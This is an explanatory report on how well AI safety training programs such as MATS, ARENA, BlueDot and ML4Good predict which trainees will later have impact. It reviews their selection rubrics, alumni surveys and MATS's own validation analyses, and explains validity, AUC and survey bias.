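# How Well Early Observation Predicts Which AI Safety Trainees Will Matter

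## What would it mean to predict which trainees will matter?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend. Technical researchers test, monitor and try to understand AI models, while people in governance work on laws, standards and institutions.

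BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, estimates that the AI safety field has only a few thousand people. Many newcomers enter through short training programs, which have grown very large relative to the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing technical research fellowships in 2026 alone. The staff and researchers who run such programs observe each trainee for a few hours to a few months, then advise funders, mentors and employers on whom to back. How well they can identify the people who will later matter in so short a time depends a good deal on what "matter" means.

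### Courses, bootcamps and fellowships

An introductory course teaches the main ideas to people who are still deciding whether to work in the field. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours, over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call led by an expert. BlueDot's staff also look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers.

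Bootcamps teach practical skills, full-time and in person. ARENA, which trains people in machine-learning engineering in London, ran its eighth round over five weeks in May and June 2026. The round drew 571 applications, and 26 people finished. ML4Good's bootcamps run for eight days with about 20 people each, and it has a separate track for people going into policy, strategy or media work (ML4Good, 2026).

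In a fellowship, the trainee does research with an experienced researcher as mentor. The Autumn 2026 program at MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, is full-time for ten weeks, and fellows meet their mentors for at least an hour a week. Fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and in recent cohorts MATS accepted roughly 80% of those who applied. Some fellows can therefore be observed for a year or more, but only those who have already made a good impression.

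*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* (2026) gives the usual order of these programs as a course, then a bootcamp, then a part-time online fellowship, then a full-time paid one. Acceptance rates fall along this sequence, from about 20% at SPAR, a large part-time fellowship, to about 5% at MATS. Finishing one program also helps an applicant get into the next, so an early judgment about a trainee can influence later ones.

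### Why anyone wants to know early

Employers want to predict which trainees will matter because a wrong hire takes up time they do not have. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Technical organizations told him that they lack senior people to supervise juniors, so they look for hires who need little supervision. They trust the word of a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Fellowships produce this kind of evidence, but the interviewees complained that three months is often too short to tell a truly independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some asked for longer evaluations. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people. It is hard to do both with the same amount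 of mentor time.

For funders, the reasoning depends on what people in the field call the multiplier effect. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal argues that a person who spends a little time drawing an equally talented friend into the field for a whole career has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, on a team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. Much of this argument depends on the friend being equally talented. A less talented recruit would probably add less, so funders have reason to care who is recruited.

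Kairos (2026), the organization that runs SPAR, assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent", meaning that a few people account for a large part of the total value, and it concentrates on roughly the top tenth of SPAR's participants. It is also building a shared database where organizations can look up promising people. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos has had to automate much of its screening. Kairos now thinks that its most promising participants begin to have an impact within five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected. But that estimate covers only the people Kairos had already singled out, and without the same figure for everyone else, nobody can tell whether it chose the right ones.

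### Four things one might predict

Psychologists who study hiring use the term "criterion" for the later outcome being predicted. People in AI safety use at least four criteria for trainees, and they often switch between them without saying so.

The nearest outcome to predict is good work during the program. A mentor who has seen the work can judge it within weeks, but it is still hard to measure well. ARENA measures learning mostly by asking participants to rate themselves. Their average confidence in reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10, which may not match what they can now build. In fellowships, the result also depends on the project, and some MATS mentors choose its direction themselves, so a strong fellow with an unlucky project can look mediocre after ten weeks.

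The next outcome is a job in the field, which takes months or years to show. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, while BlueDot reports that 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of a course. The two figures use different definitions and populations, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that for most other fellowships there is little information on how many participants stay. Employment is also a coarse measure. If three quarters of alumni have jobs in the field, having one doesn't distinguish the exceptional from the competent. It also doesn't show what a program contributed. Six of the 26 people who finished ARENA's bootcamp had full-time safety jobs lined up when it ended, but all six had their offers before it began. Employers also rely on mentors' opinions when they hire, so a mentor's rating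 may predict a job partly because the employer heard it.

Publications and citations come later still, and they accumulate slowly and unevenly. MATS's call for summer 2026 applicants listed more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. Its page for winter 2027 lists more than 215 papers and 17,000 citations. The paper count grew by about two fifths while citations more than doubled, so anyone who ranked fellows by citations at the earlier date would have had less than half of the later total. These totals also cover the whole organization and don't show how many fellows account for most of them. Citations miss nearly everything that a policy adviser, a manager or a broadcaster does.

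Funders mostly care about lasting influence on research or public debate, which takes the longest to appear and has no agreed unit of measurement. One example is Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in MATS in early 2023, concluded that nobody was building tests for deceptive behavior in AI models, and started Apollo Research to build them. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, but this figure doesn't measure how many of those startups last.

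Some of the career histories Bergal collected show that the nearer criteria can have little to do with this one. Ryan Kidd applied without success to two research institutes before he joined the pilot round of MATS. While still a fellow, he sent one of the organizers a document on how he would improve the program. They invited him onto the team, and he has co-led MATS since late 2022. Even a perfectly accurate rating of his research would have missed his work on the program itself, which is where he became influential. Another of her cases, a man with a background in film and television acting, moved through workshops and teaching into making videos for 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organization. These cases show that influence can come from a skill the program was not assessing, but they don't show how common such routes are, because Bergal chose people whose careers had gone well.

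### A criterion that moves

In its reports on what employers need, MATS uses its own scheme to sort contributors into three kinds. Iterators run experiments quickly and advance existing research agendas. Connectors open new lines of research. Amplifiers make other people's work more effective by managing projects, supporting researchers or turning technical findings into policy.

When Teichman interviewed technical organizations, they mostly wanted iterators. But most expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work of running experiments. Some teams at the leading AI companies said their processes had "completely changed" in three years. Demand for amplifiers was growing too, especially in governance, and by April 2026 Kairos was arguing that the field's largest gap was now in generalists rather than researchers.

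This evidence is weak. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions from interviews, and he gives no count behind "majority". When a reader asked how accurate the forecasts in MATS's previous talent report (2024) had been, he replied that MATS had not formally checked. Employers could also easily be wrong about what they will want in two years.

If they are even partly right, though, the people rating trainees have a problem, because a ten-week project on a topic the mentor proposed mostly exercises the skills of an iterator. A would-be connector may spend those weeks on an idea that fails, or that succeeds long after the final presentation. A program could rate iteration very accurately and still forecast influence badly, because the field rewards something else by the time the trainees reach mid-career. The interviewees suggested that the most essential skill was research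 taste, the ability to choose promising directions and scope projects without constant guidance. They also thought it was about the hardest to cultivate.

### Putting a number on prediction

A small invented example is enough to explain the statistical terms. Suppose a bootcamp scores ten trainees from 10 (best) to 1, with no ties, and checks two years later which of them work in AI safety. The four who do had scored 10, 8, 7 and 3.

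The score is the *predictor*, and working in the field is the *criterion*. The *base rate* is the share of all trainees who reach the outcome, here 40%, so a staff member who knew nothing about the trainees could guess "yes" for every one and be right 40% of the time. *Validity* is the correlation between predictor and criterion, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. Here it is about 0.43.

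The *AUC* ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly drawn success has a higher score than a randomly drawn failure. Four successes and six failures make 24 success-failure pairs, and the success has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. With only ten people, a single outcome can change the AUC substantially. If the trainee who scored 3 had not found a job, it would have been 0.90.

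*Reliability* is how consistent a measure is when repeated. If a second staff member scored the same ten people and ranked them quite differently, the scores would have low reliability, which would limit how well they could predict anything. In the standard model of measurement error, validity cannot exceed the square root of the predictor's reliability, so a rating with a reliability of 0.5 can have a validity of at most about 0.71. An unreliable criterion lowers that maximum further.

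Correlations are easier to grasp when translated into probabilities. Ruscio and Gera (2013) credit McGraw and Wong with introducing the common-language effect size in 1992, the probability that a random member of one group outscores a random member of another. This equals the AUC. Dunlap's *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (1994) extended the idea to correlations. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) cite some evidence that readers find such probabilities easier to understand and more useful than the traditional statistics.

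For trainees, the question becomes how often the higher-rated of two drawn at random turns out better. If ratings and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution (two linked bell curves) with correlation r, the probability is 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians.

The difference between the two trainees' ratings and the difference between their outcomes also have correlation r, and the higher-rated trainee turns out better whenever both differences have the same sign. Plotted against each other, uncorrelated differences form a round cloud, half of which lies in the two quarters of the plane where the signs match. A positive correlation stretches the cloud along the diagonal. Rescaling the axes to make the cloud round again widens each of those quarters from π/2 to π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the sum of the two angles by the full circle, 2π, gives the formula, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

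| Validity (r) | Chance that the higher-rated of two trainees turns out better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

At a validity of 0.3, then, a funder who always backs the higher-rated of two trainees picks the better one 60 times in 100, where a coin would manage 50. Over hundreds of decisions that is worth having. As a verdict on one person it is weak. (The formula needs an outcome that comes in degrees, so the 0.43 from the bootcamp example, where the outcome was yes or no, does not belong in it.)

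Citations and influence are far from normally distributed, but the odds depend only on who ranks above whom. Stretching out the top of the scale therefore leaves them unchanged, provided that the ranks of ratings and outcomes are related in the way the normal model implies. The odds don't reflect the size of the difference between two trainees. Passing over a future founder of an important organization counts as one wrong pair, the same as confusing two trainees who would have had nearly identical careers. If Kairos is right about heavy tails, a handful of wrong pairs account for most of what a funder stands to lose.

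## What do programs see of their trainees, and what do they record afterwards?

Measuring how often a program misses a future founder requires comparing each trainee's early ratings with what they did later. Some programs now keep very detailed early ratings, but afterwards they mostly record whether alumni have jobs in the field, and they rarely link this to the ratings.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

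Until recently, each research stream at MATS (a mentor, or a few mentors who take fellows together) reviewed its own applicants. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of an earlier round, illustrates how uneven this was. The first part of the form listed 18 mentors, ten of whom had their own questions, some requiring a few sentences and others several hundred words. The applicant wrote answers for 13 mentors across the whole form and got interviews with three of them. The applicant accepted an offer from a mentor whose questions they had not had time to answer.

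MATS moved the early review into one central process for its tenth cohort, in summer 2026, and described it that May in a set of 31 analyses (MATS, 2026). The 2,203 applicants submitted their background, experience and motivation, and chose among tracks such as empirical research, theory, and policy and strategy. A language model then screened out people who clearly fell below a minimum bar.

A language model also scored the remaining applications against written rubrics. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives the formula for the empirical track:

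composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The technical execution score is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). Before adding up the scores, MATS multiplies the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent, or 0.60 if it is distant.

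The multiplier has a large effect on the composite score. A hypothetical applicant who scores 8 out of 10 for research skills, 6.8 for technical execution and 6 for soft skills gets a composite of 7.28 with directly relevant experience, but 5.68 with distant experience. That 1.6-point drop is larger than the 1.5 points gained by going from 0 to 10 on soft skills. There is a case for this if mentors need someone who can start on their topic at once, but it counts heavily against a good researcher from another field.

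About 445 people applied in policy and strategy and 250 in technical governance. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that the rubric for these applicants replaced technical execution with analytical communication and used two relevance multipliers, one for policy and one for technical work. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* describes several measures that MATS collected outside the composite, including a standardized coding test, a score for past engagement with AI safety, and a score for how the applicant ranked different risks from AI.

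Around 600 applicants reached the research streams, and the process ended earlier for the other 1,600 or so. Those who got through chose the streams they wanted, and the streams could interview, test and rank them. In the empirical track, 394 people took a two-part test of research taste, and 82 took a writing test for policy and governance. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports a correlation of 0.64 between scores on the two parts of the research-taste test, so the second part partly repeated the first. About 120 applicants received offers, roughly 5% of all applicants and 20% of those the streams reviewed. Another 63 or so went on a waiting list.

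To check its selection process, MATS mainly looks at whether at least one stream ranked the applicant. This is sensible, because the number of offers depends on the number of places. But a rank is an opinion about someone who has not yet done any work in the program, and streams value different skills. MATS found that interpretability streams put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while streams working on the control and oversight of AI systems favored software engineering and soft skills.

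Mentors learn much more once the program starts. A mentor who meets a fellow for the minimum of an hour a week spends about ten hours talking with them over a ten-week program, and also reads whatever code and drafts the fellow shares. Mentors then rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. In earlier cohorts, application data only partly predicted these ratings.

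### Neel Nanda's longer trial

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally. He also mentors at MATS, where he runs a separate selection process in which applicants do research before he decides whom to admit. The round he advertised in mid-2025 went as follows.

| Step | What the candidate did | People |
|---|---|---|
| Application, due August 29 | About 12 hours (at most 20) on a research problem of their choice, with up to two more for a summary | Open to all |
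| Exploration, September 29 to October 31 | Three weeks of part-time study and small projects online, then a two-week full-time research sprint in pairs | About 32 |
| Research, January 5 to March 27 | Twelve weeks in person, writing a paper in pairs | About 8 |

Nanda let applicants use language models freely to see how well they would do research with the tools they would actually have. He looked for clear writing, technical skill, skepticism and good taste in problems, and said his ideal application would teach him something new. The November decision on who would go on to the research phase depended mostly on the sprint.

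By then a successful candidate had done at least 12 hours of research alone and about 80 hours in the sprint, assuming a normal working week. That is far more research than an application form can show. The sprint is an imperfect measure of individuals, though, because two people produce each project and a strong partner can make up for a weak one. In the research phase Nanda met each pair for an hour and a half a week, or 18 hours over twelve weeks, shared between the two. Even after designing such a demanding process, he called his assessment of applicants' potential "still super noisy".

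In Nanda's previous round, five of his eight fellows had little earlier experience of mechanistic interpretability. A relevance multiplier counts against people like them. Nanda's process and MATS's disagreed about some candidates for summer 2026. MATS identified 14 trainees from Nanda's process who had failed its rubric stage, and streams ranked eight of them (57%) anyway, mostly through Nanda's own selection. That is a small group, and the rankings don't show which process was right about them.

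Nanda also reported outcomes for some of the people he turned down after the exploration phase of that previous round. Five found other mentors at MATS as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten write papers from their sprint projects. So at least some of the people he turned down were good enough to work with another mentor or write a paper.

### Shorter programs

ML4Good typically gets 130 to 150 applications for a bootcamp, interviews about 40 people and takes about 20. Participants agree to spend 10 to 20 hours preparing and to answer surveys afterwards. Its staff then see them full-time, but only for eight days.

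Introductory courses can be much less selective. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers for that year's course. An employer can learn very little about someone from an offer when the course accepts three quarters of its applicants.

Programs also define success differently. *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report* (Li, JamesH and Fox, 2024) sets out the four criteria by which ARENA judged its 33-person fourth round. Three concern what the bootcamp does for participants: teaching them machine-learning skills, bringing them into the AI safety community and speeding up their move into the field. The other, to "source high-quality participants", credits the program for the people it admitted. This is reasonable for a funder, because finding good people is useful work, but if staff judge quality from the application, they are only confirming their own opinion.

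### What programs publish about their alumni

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited the published results of 17 training programs, including MATS, ARENA, BlueDot, SPAR, AI Safety Camp and the Anthropic Fellows program. She used AI to find the figures and then checked each one against the live page.

| Published by the program | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
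| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

Some of the highest figures appeared in advertising. LASR Labs, which runs a research program, said in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which places people in AI policy, reported 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. Thomas-Walters found no impact report from either. She also found organizations giving different figures for the same thing on different pages, which she attributed to the difficulty of keeping numbers up to date.

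She argued that the programs already have what they need for a near-miss comparison, because they all score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details. This is clearly true of the competitive fellowships, but not of every course, as BlueDot's 2022 numbers show.

Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that MATS is the best funded of these programs and tries to share a lot of data. He added that Coefficient Giving had carried out several very detailed investigations of MATS's impact without publishing them, and he expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees. MATS was also updating its own impact analysis. He thought that AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programs had less reason to.

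Kidd is probably right about the incentives, and the unpublished investigations may have given Coefficient Giving good grounds for its grants. But mentors and employers can't use them, and outsiders can't tell whether they compared early ratings with later careers or only assessed whether the program as a whole was worth the money. One person in the discussion said that a funder choosing between grants is doing a different job from someone measuring a program's effect. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but thought people with the necessary expertise in AI safety strategy would be hard to hire.

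### Who is missing from the data

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programs. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

A response rate of 46% means that about 157 people could have answered and about 85 did not. The true share in the field could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of those 85 were in it, to about 90%, if all of them were. Both extremes are unlikely. The true share is probably below 78%, because people with good news are usually more willing to fill in a survey.

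The survey is even weaker evidence of what MATS itself contributed. In it, 78% of respondents said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program, but MATS combined the two answers, and "possibly" tells us very little. Another question found that 30% would have taken part with no stipend at all. Thomas-Walters thinks that people this motivated might well have found their way into the field anyway, in which case MATS may be measuring whom it selects rather than what it does for them. Kidd replies that MATS mainly aims to speed up careers, but only 24% of respondents said it had brought a publication forward by a month or more.

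The survey recorded the largest successes in an open question about other outcomes, where one respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. For a funder, this may be the most important answer in the survey. But free-text answers are hard to compare with early ratings, and a founder who didn't reply would not appear in the data.

A second survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, 106 of them from cohorts with application records. MATS warns that answering was voluntary and that the sample leans heavily toward engaged and successful alumni. The survey's results also depend on how long respondents have been out of the program. In a group from the seventh cohort, 75% had a publication, compared with 40% and 33% in the two groups from the eighth, which ran that summer.

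Some of the employment figures are hard to believe. In one eighth-cohort group, MATS counts all 18 respondents as working at a frontier AI lab and 94% as working at an AI safety organization. Either the categories overlap almost completely or the coding contains a mistake. According to the commentary, alumni thought connections and credentials had helped them most, but they mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24).

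Another 21 people mentioned a reference from their mentor, which fits the worry that mentor ratings may predict jobs partly because employers hear them.

Christopher Clay used LinkedIn profiles rather than surveys. He went through 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine programs, including MATS, GovAI and ERA, and estimated that about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. He called the estimate preliminary because he relied on AI tools to extract the data and on his own judgment of what counts as AI safety work. He estimated that the profiles cover between a third and a half of all alumni. He found 218 people from MATS, which by its own count had 446 alumni.

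LinkedIn profiles are easier to get than survey answers, but the gaps in the data are not random either. People who left the field have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship, which would make the 80% too high. One reader suggested that some senior people remove the fellowship from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages. If so, the dataset is missing some of the people whose early ratings would be most interesting to check.

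Clay also found that 21.5% of the people in his data had done at least one other fellowship. At ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20% went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% at MATS. Several programs may have rated the same person early on, but their ratings aren't independent, because getting into one program helps with getting into the next.

For its 2022 course, BlueDot looked up all 342 people it had admitted, checking their LinkedIn profiles, websites and blog posts for signs of work on AI safety. It had already estimated from the application forms that only 18 of them, about 5%, were doing such work at the start. This method depends on what people put online, but it includes people who would ignore a survey, and BlueDot can separate those who entered the field later from those who were already in it.

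### Two more careful assessments

AI Safety Camp is a part-time program in which small teams work on research projects. The outside assessment that Kidd mentioned is *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which Holton and Yagudin wrote for Arb Research and published in January 2024. The camp's organizers paid for it and commented on a draft, and both of Arb's directors are alumni of the camp, though Holton carried out the investigation independently.

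Arb Research used surveys and participant tracking to estimate that 5–10% of the camp's participants plausibly became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. This is a much more modest claim than a placement rate because it tries to exclude people who would have become researchers anyway. The estimate still relies on judgment because there was no comparison group. Arb warned that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so even those whose involvement rose sharply may not have needed the camp.

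ML4Good published its own assessment in 2026 and said the audit had prompted this. It had chosen its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps. It reported the response rate, tried to estimate results for the alumni who hadn't answered, and included the full cost per outcome. It had not followed up rejected applicants, but said it would aim to do so for the next cohort.

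One person who has worked with ML4Good and rated hundreds of applicants for such programs doubted that a comparison around the cutoff would capture what matters most. They thought ML4Good runs its bootcamps mostly for the three best participants, who often have more impact than all the others combined. They could not remember anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth during or after the program.

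This is one of the few statements about whether early ratings rank admitted people correctly, and it comes from memory. It is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In a bootcamp of 20, the bottom tenth is two people. If the ratings were worthless, there would still be an 80% chance that neither finished in the top two, and about a 7% chance that this would hold in all twelve bootcamps. The rater may well be right that the ratings contain some information, but ML4Good would need to check its records to learn how much.

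### Why a placement rate cannot test the ratings

Most published figures are placement rates, the share of alumni who now work in the field. Suppose a program admits 60 fellows, rates them at the start, and later finds that 48 of them, or 80%, have jobs in AI safety. The placement rate could be 80% whether the fellows with higher ratings were more likely, equally likely or less likely than the others to get those jobs.

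| Quality of the ratings | Placed, of the 30 rated higher | Placed, of the 30 rated lower | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as possible | 30 | 18 | 80% |
| No information | 24 | 24 | 80% |
| Completely backwards | 18 | 30 | 80% |

The placement rate is the base rate among admitted fellows, and it is the same in every row. To tell the rows apart, the program has to match each fellow's rating with that fellow's outcome. Even a comparison with rejected applicants would not show how the fellows rank against each other, because a program can be good at rejecting unsuitable applicants without knowing which of its fellows is the best.

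Very high placement rates make the ratings harder to test. In five of the nine groups in MATS's 2025 survey, every respondent worked at an AI safety organization, so an AUC cannot be calculated for those groups. A program would need an outcome that varies even among fellows who all work in the field, such as expert judgments of their research several years later.

Kidd objects that the most important results of MATS, such as new organizations and leading roles, take six to eighteen months to appear, a long wait when he expects very powerful AI within a few years. That time has long passed for the people in the 2024 survey, but they applied when each stream judged its own applicants, so they have no common score to compare with their careers. The summer 2026 applicants, including most of those MATS rejected, do have scores from a central process, but their careers have had only a few months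 to develop.

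## Have MATS's scores and ratings predicted how fellows did?

MATS has tested several of the steps between a central application score and an established career, but it can't yet follow anyone from one to the other. It used application records, mentor ratings, graded research plans and alumni publications from its sixth to tenth cohorts. The results, published on a website dated May 10, 2026, are the most direct evidence so far on how well early judgments of AI safety trainees predict their later work.

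The site is a working document for the people planning the next round, and it has no named author. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mentions a CLAUDE.md file, where programmers leave instructions for an AI coding agent, so an agent probably did much of the work. MATS ran 31 analyses with no overall correction for the number of comparisons, so some of the striking results are probably flukes. It relied instead on checking whether results turned up again in another cohort. Most of the tests involving performance use 50 to 100 fellows. MATS also tested its statistical models on the same people it had fitted them to, so the models look more accurate than they would on new applicants.

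The written summaries don't always match the tables, either, and where they differ it is safer to rely on the tables. According to one summary, ranked applicants scored "visibly higher" on the policy writing test, but in MATS's figures the ranked and unranked groups have the same mean (3.2) and median (3.5).

The main results for three cohorts are below. R², which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in an outcome that a statistical model accounts for. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation.

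| Predictor and outcome | Measure | 7th cohort | 8th cohort | 9th cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test and admission | AUC | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Coding test and mentor rating | Correlation | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| All application data and mentor rating | R² | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Application data and later publication | AUC | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Research plan and mentor rating | Correlation | +0.23 | +0.11 | +0.06 |
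| Research plan and later publication | Correlation | +0.08 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The tenth cohort is missing because its mentors had not yet rated anyone.

### Who gets in

In the seventh to ninth cohorts, applicants took the same industry coding test from CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test separated admitted from rejected applicants fairly well, with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.78. This is partly circular, because the score helped determine who was admitted. For summer 2026, MATS used a custom version of the test and left it out of the composite score. Among applicants who reached the streams, MATS found that the test had an AUC of only 0.61 for predicting whether any stream ranked them.

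The composite had an AUC of 0.82 for predicting which applicants streams would rank across the whole empirical track. Most of that comes from the composite's use in deciding which applications reached the streams, since a stream can't rank an application it never receives. Among the 791 applicants who reached the streams by MATS's count (its other pages say about 600), the AUC was 0.68. When MATS calculated which weights would best have matched the streams' choices, machine-learning engineering got a weight of zero, although it makes up half of the technical execution score. The improvement from the new weights, from 0.67 to 0.71, was within the margin of error.

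In the research-taste test, applicants evaluate a hypothetical research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.63 for predicting who was ranked, about the same as the composite's 0.62 among the same 393 people. The two scores had almost no correlation (0.03), so they seem to measure different things, but adding the test to the composite improved the AUC by only about 0.05, with an interval that just included zero. Streams ranked 47% of those graded "exceeds expectations" and 12% of those graded "below expectations". MATS also flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools. Their average score was 64.2, almost the same as the top grade's 64.4, so without the flag their scores would have placed them among the best applicants.

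Several weak signals together identified a small group of applicants whom streams were more likely to rank. MATS's *Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* counts how many of five measures each applicant was above the median on. Streams ranked 16 of the 24 applicants who were above the median on all five, compared with 9% of those above it on one or none. But across all applicants, the count predicted ranking no better than the composite alone (AUC 0.68 for both).

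The rubric did at least as well in policy and governance as in the empirical track. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* gives AUCs of 0.71 for policy and strategy and 0.75 for technical governance. The writing test is the only test aimed at people who might one day advise governments or write for the public. Its AUC was 0.53, close to guessing, but with 82 people the interval MATS gives runs from 0.38 to 0.69.

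According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization and 7.2% of other applicants. Such a referee may know something useful about the applicant's work, or having one may only show that the applicant already has contacts in the field.

Returning applicants did much better than first-timers. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants and 6.2% of the 1,633 first-timers. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but nearly half of those ranked. MATS concludes that the gap comes mostly from the early stages and narrows substantially among applicants who reach the streams. In that group, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. The ratio is smaller than in the full pool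 (about 1.8, down from 2.4), but the difference is larger (11 percentage points, up from 9).

Some of these people may have improved since their first attempt. Others may have come close the first time, and so had more reason to reapply than those who were far off. MATS asked only whether they had applied before, so it can't tell the two groups apart. Either way, failing to get into one cohort was a poor reason to rule an applicant out of the next.

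### What applications say about mentor ratings

A stream's ranking is itself a forecast, and mentors find out over the following weeks whether it was a good one. Here the coding test fails. Its correlations with the mentor rating were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, in groups of 57 to 71 fellows. Pooling the three gives about −0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to +0.05. Among people already admitted, then, higher scorers were at best very slightly more likely to impress their mentors. (All of them had cleared the same selection process, which can hide a real relationship.)

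The coding score correlated negatively with the separate rating for "mission alignment" (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Perhaps MATS admitted some strong programmers who cared less about AI safety, and some committed people who were weaker programmers. But this pattern was picked out of twelve small correlations, so it may be chance. MATS recommended dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, but in a later round it still had empirical-track applicants take one or two standardized assessments, covering research taste and technical implementation.

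The full application is a better predictor than the coding test alone, though it's hard to tell by how much. MATS summarizes its R² values as "under 25%", which fits only one of the three cohorts. The values (0.08, 0.34 and 0.26) are also too high, because a model with many predictors and few people always fits some noise. Judging by the list of predictors, the model seems to have used five for the seventh cohort and nine for each of the later two. Fitting nine columns of random numbers to the 67 fellows of the eighth cohort would give an R² of about 0.14 on average.

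The standard adjustment for this lowers the three values to roughly 0, 0.23 and 0.12. For the two later cohorts, that is equivalent to correlations of 0.48 and 0.34, so the fellow with the stronger application would get the better mentor rating in 61 to 66 of every 100 pairs. Even these figures are a little too high, because MATS would have to use weights it had estimated from a few dozen people.

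Human reviewers seem to provide most of the usable information. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* compares two ways of reading the same applications from the eighth and ninth cohorts. In one, reviewers had scored research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. In the other, a language model sorted each applicant's experience into "familiar", "applied" and "expert", and MATS counted the items in each category. The reviewers' scores gave an R² of 0.16 and 0.18, or about 0.12 after adjustment. The counts gave 0.05 and 0.06, barely more than random numbers would give. The full rubric for summer 2026 turns the same evidence into finer scores, and MATS did not rerun it on the old applications, so these results don't show how well the summer 2026 process predicts outcomes.

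Referees look less useful for predicting how fellows did than they did for selection. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the ninth cohort. Those with a referee from an AI safety organization had mentor ratings 0.33 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. Those with a referee from academic machine learning were 0.49 points lower, even though streams in the following cohort were more likely to rank such applicants. With seven kinds of referee to compare, a difference of that size could easily be chance. Once MATS took the reviewers' scores into account, having an AI safety referee added nothing to R². The analysis doesn't test what referees wrote, so a warm letter and a lukewarm one from the same organization count the same.

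MATS had one opportunity to check its summer 2026 scores against a measure it had not designed, a five-hour research engineering work test taken by applicants to a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of +0.05 between MATS's composite and the work-test results of 87 people, with an interval from −0.17 to +0.26. Coding test scores had a correlation of +0.15, which is also compatible with zero. Applicants with higher mathematics scores were, if anything, less likely to finish in the top half. The composite might do better in a wider group, because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. The work test is also only a proxy for research ability.

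### What a mentor rating measures

Mentors give each fellow four scores, from domain skill to alignment with MATS's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the four scores that captures the most variation. This sum would capture about a quarter of the variation if the scores were unrelated, and all of it if they always rose and fell together. In four cohorts, it captured between 60% and 69%, with nearly equal weights on the four scores. That implies an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of scores.

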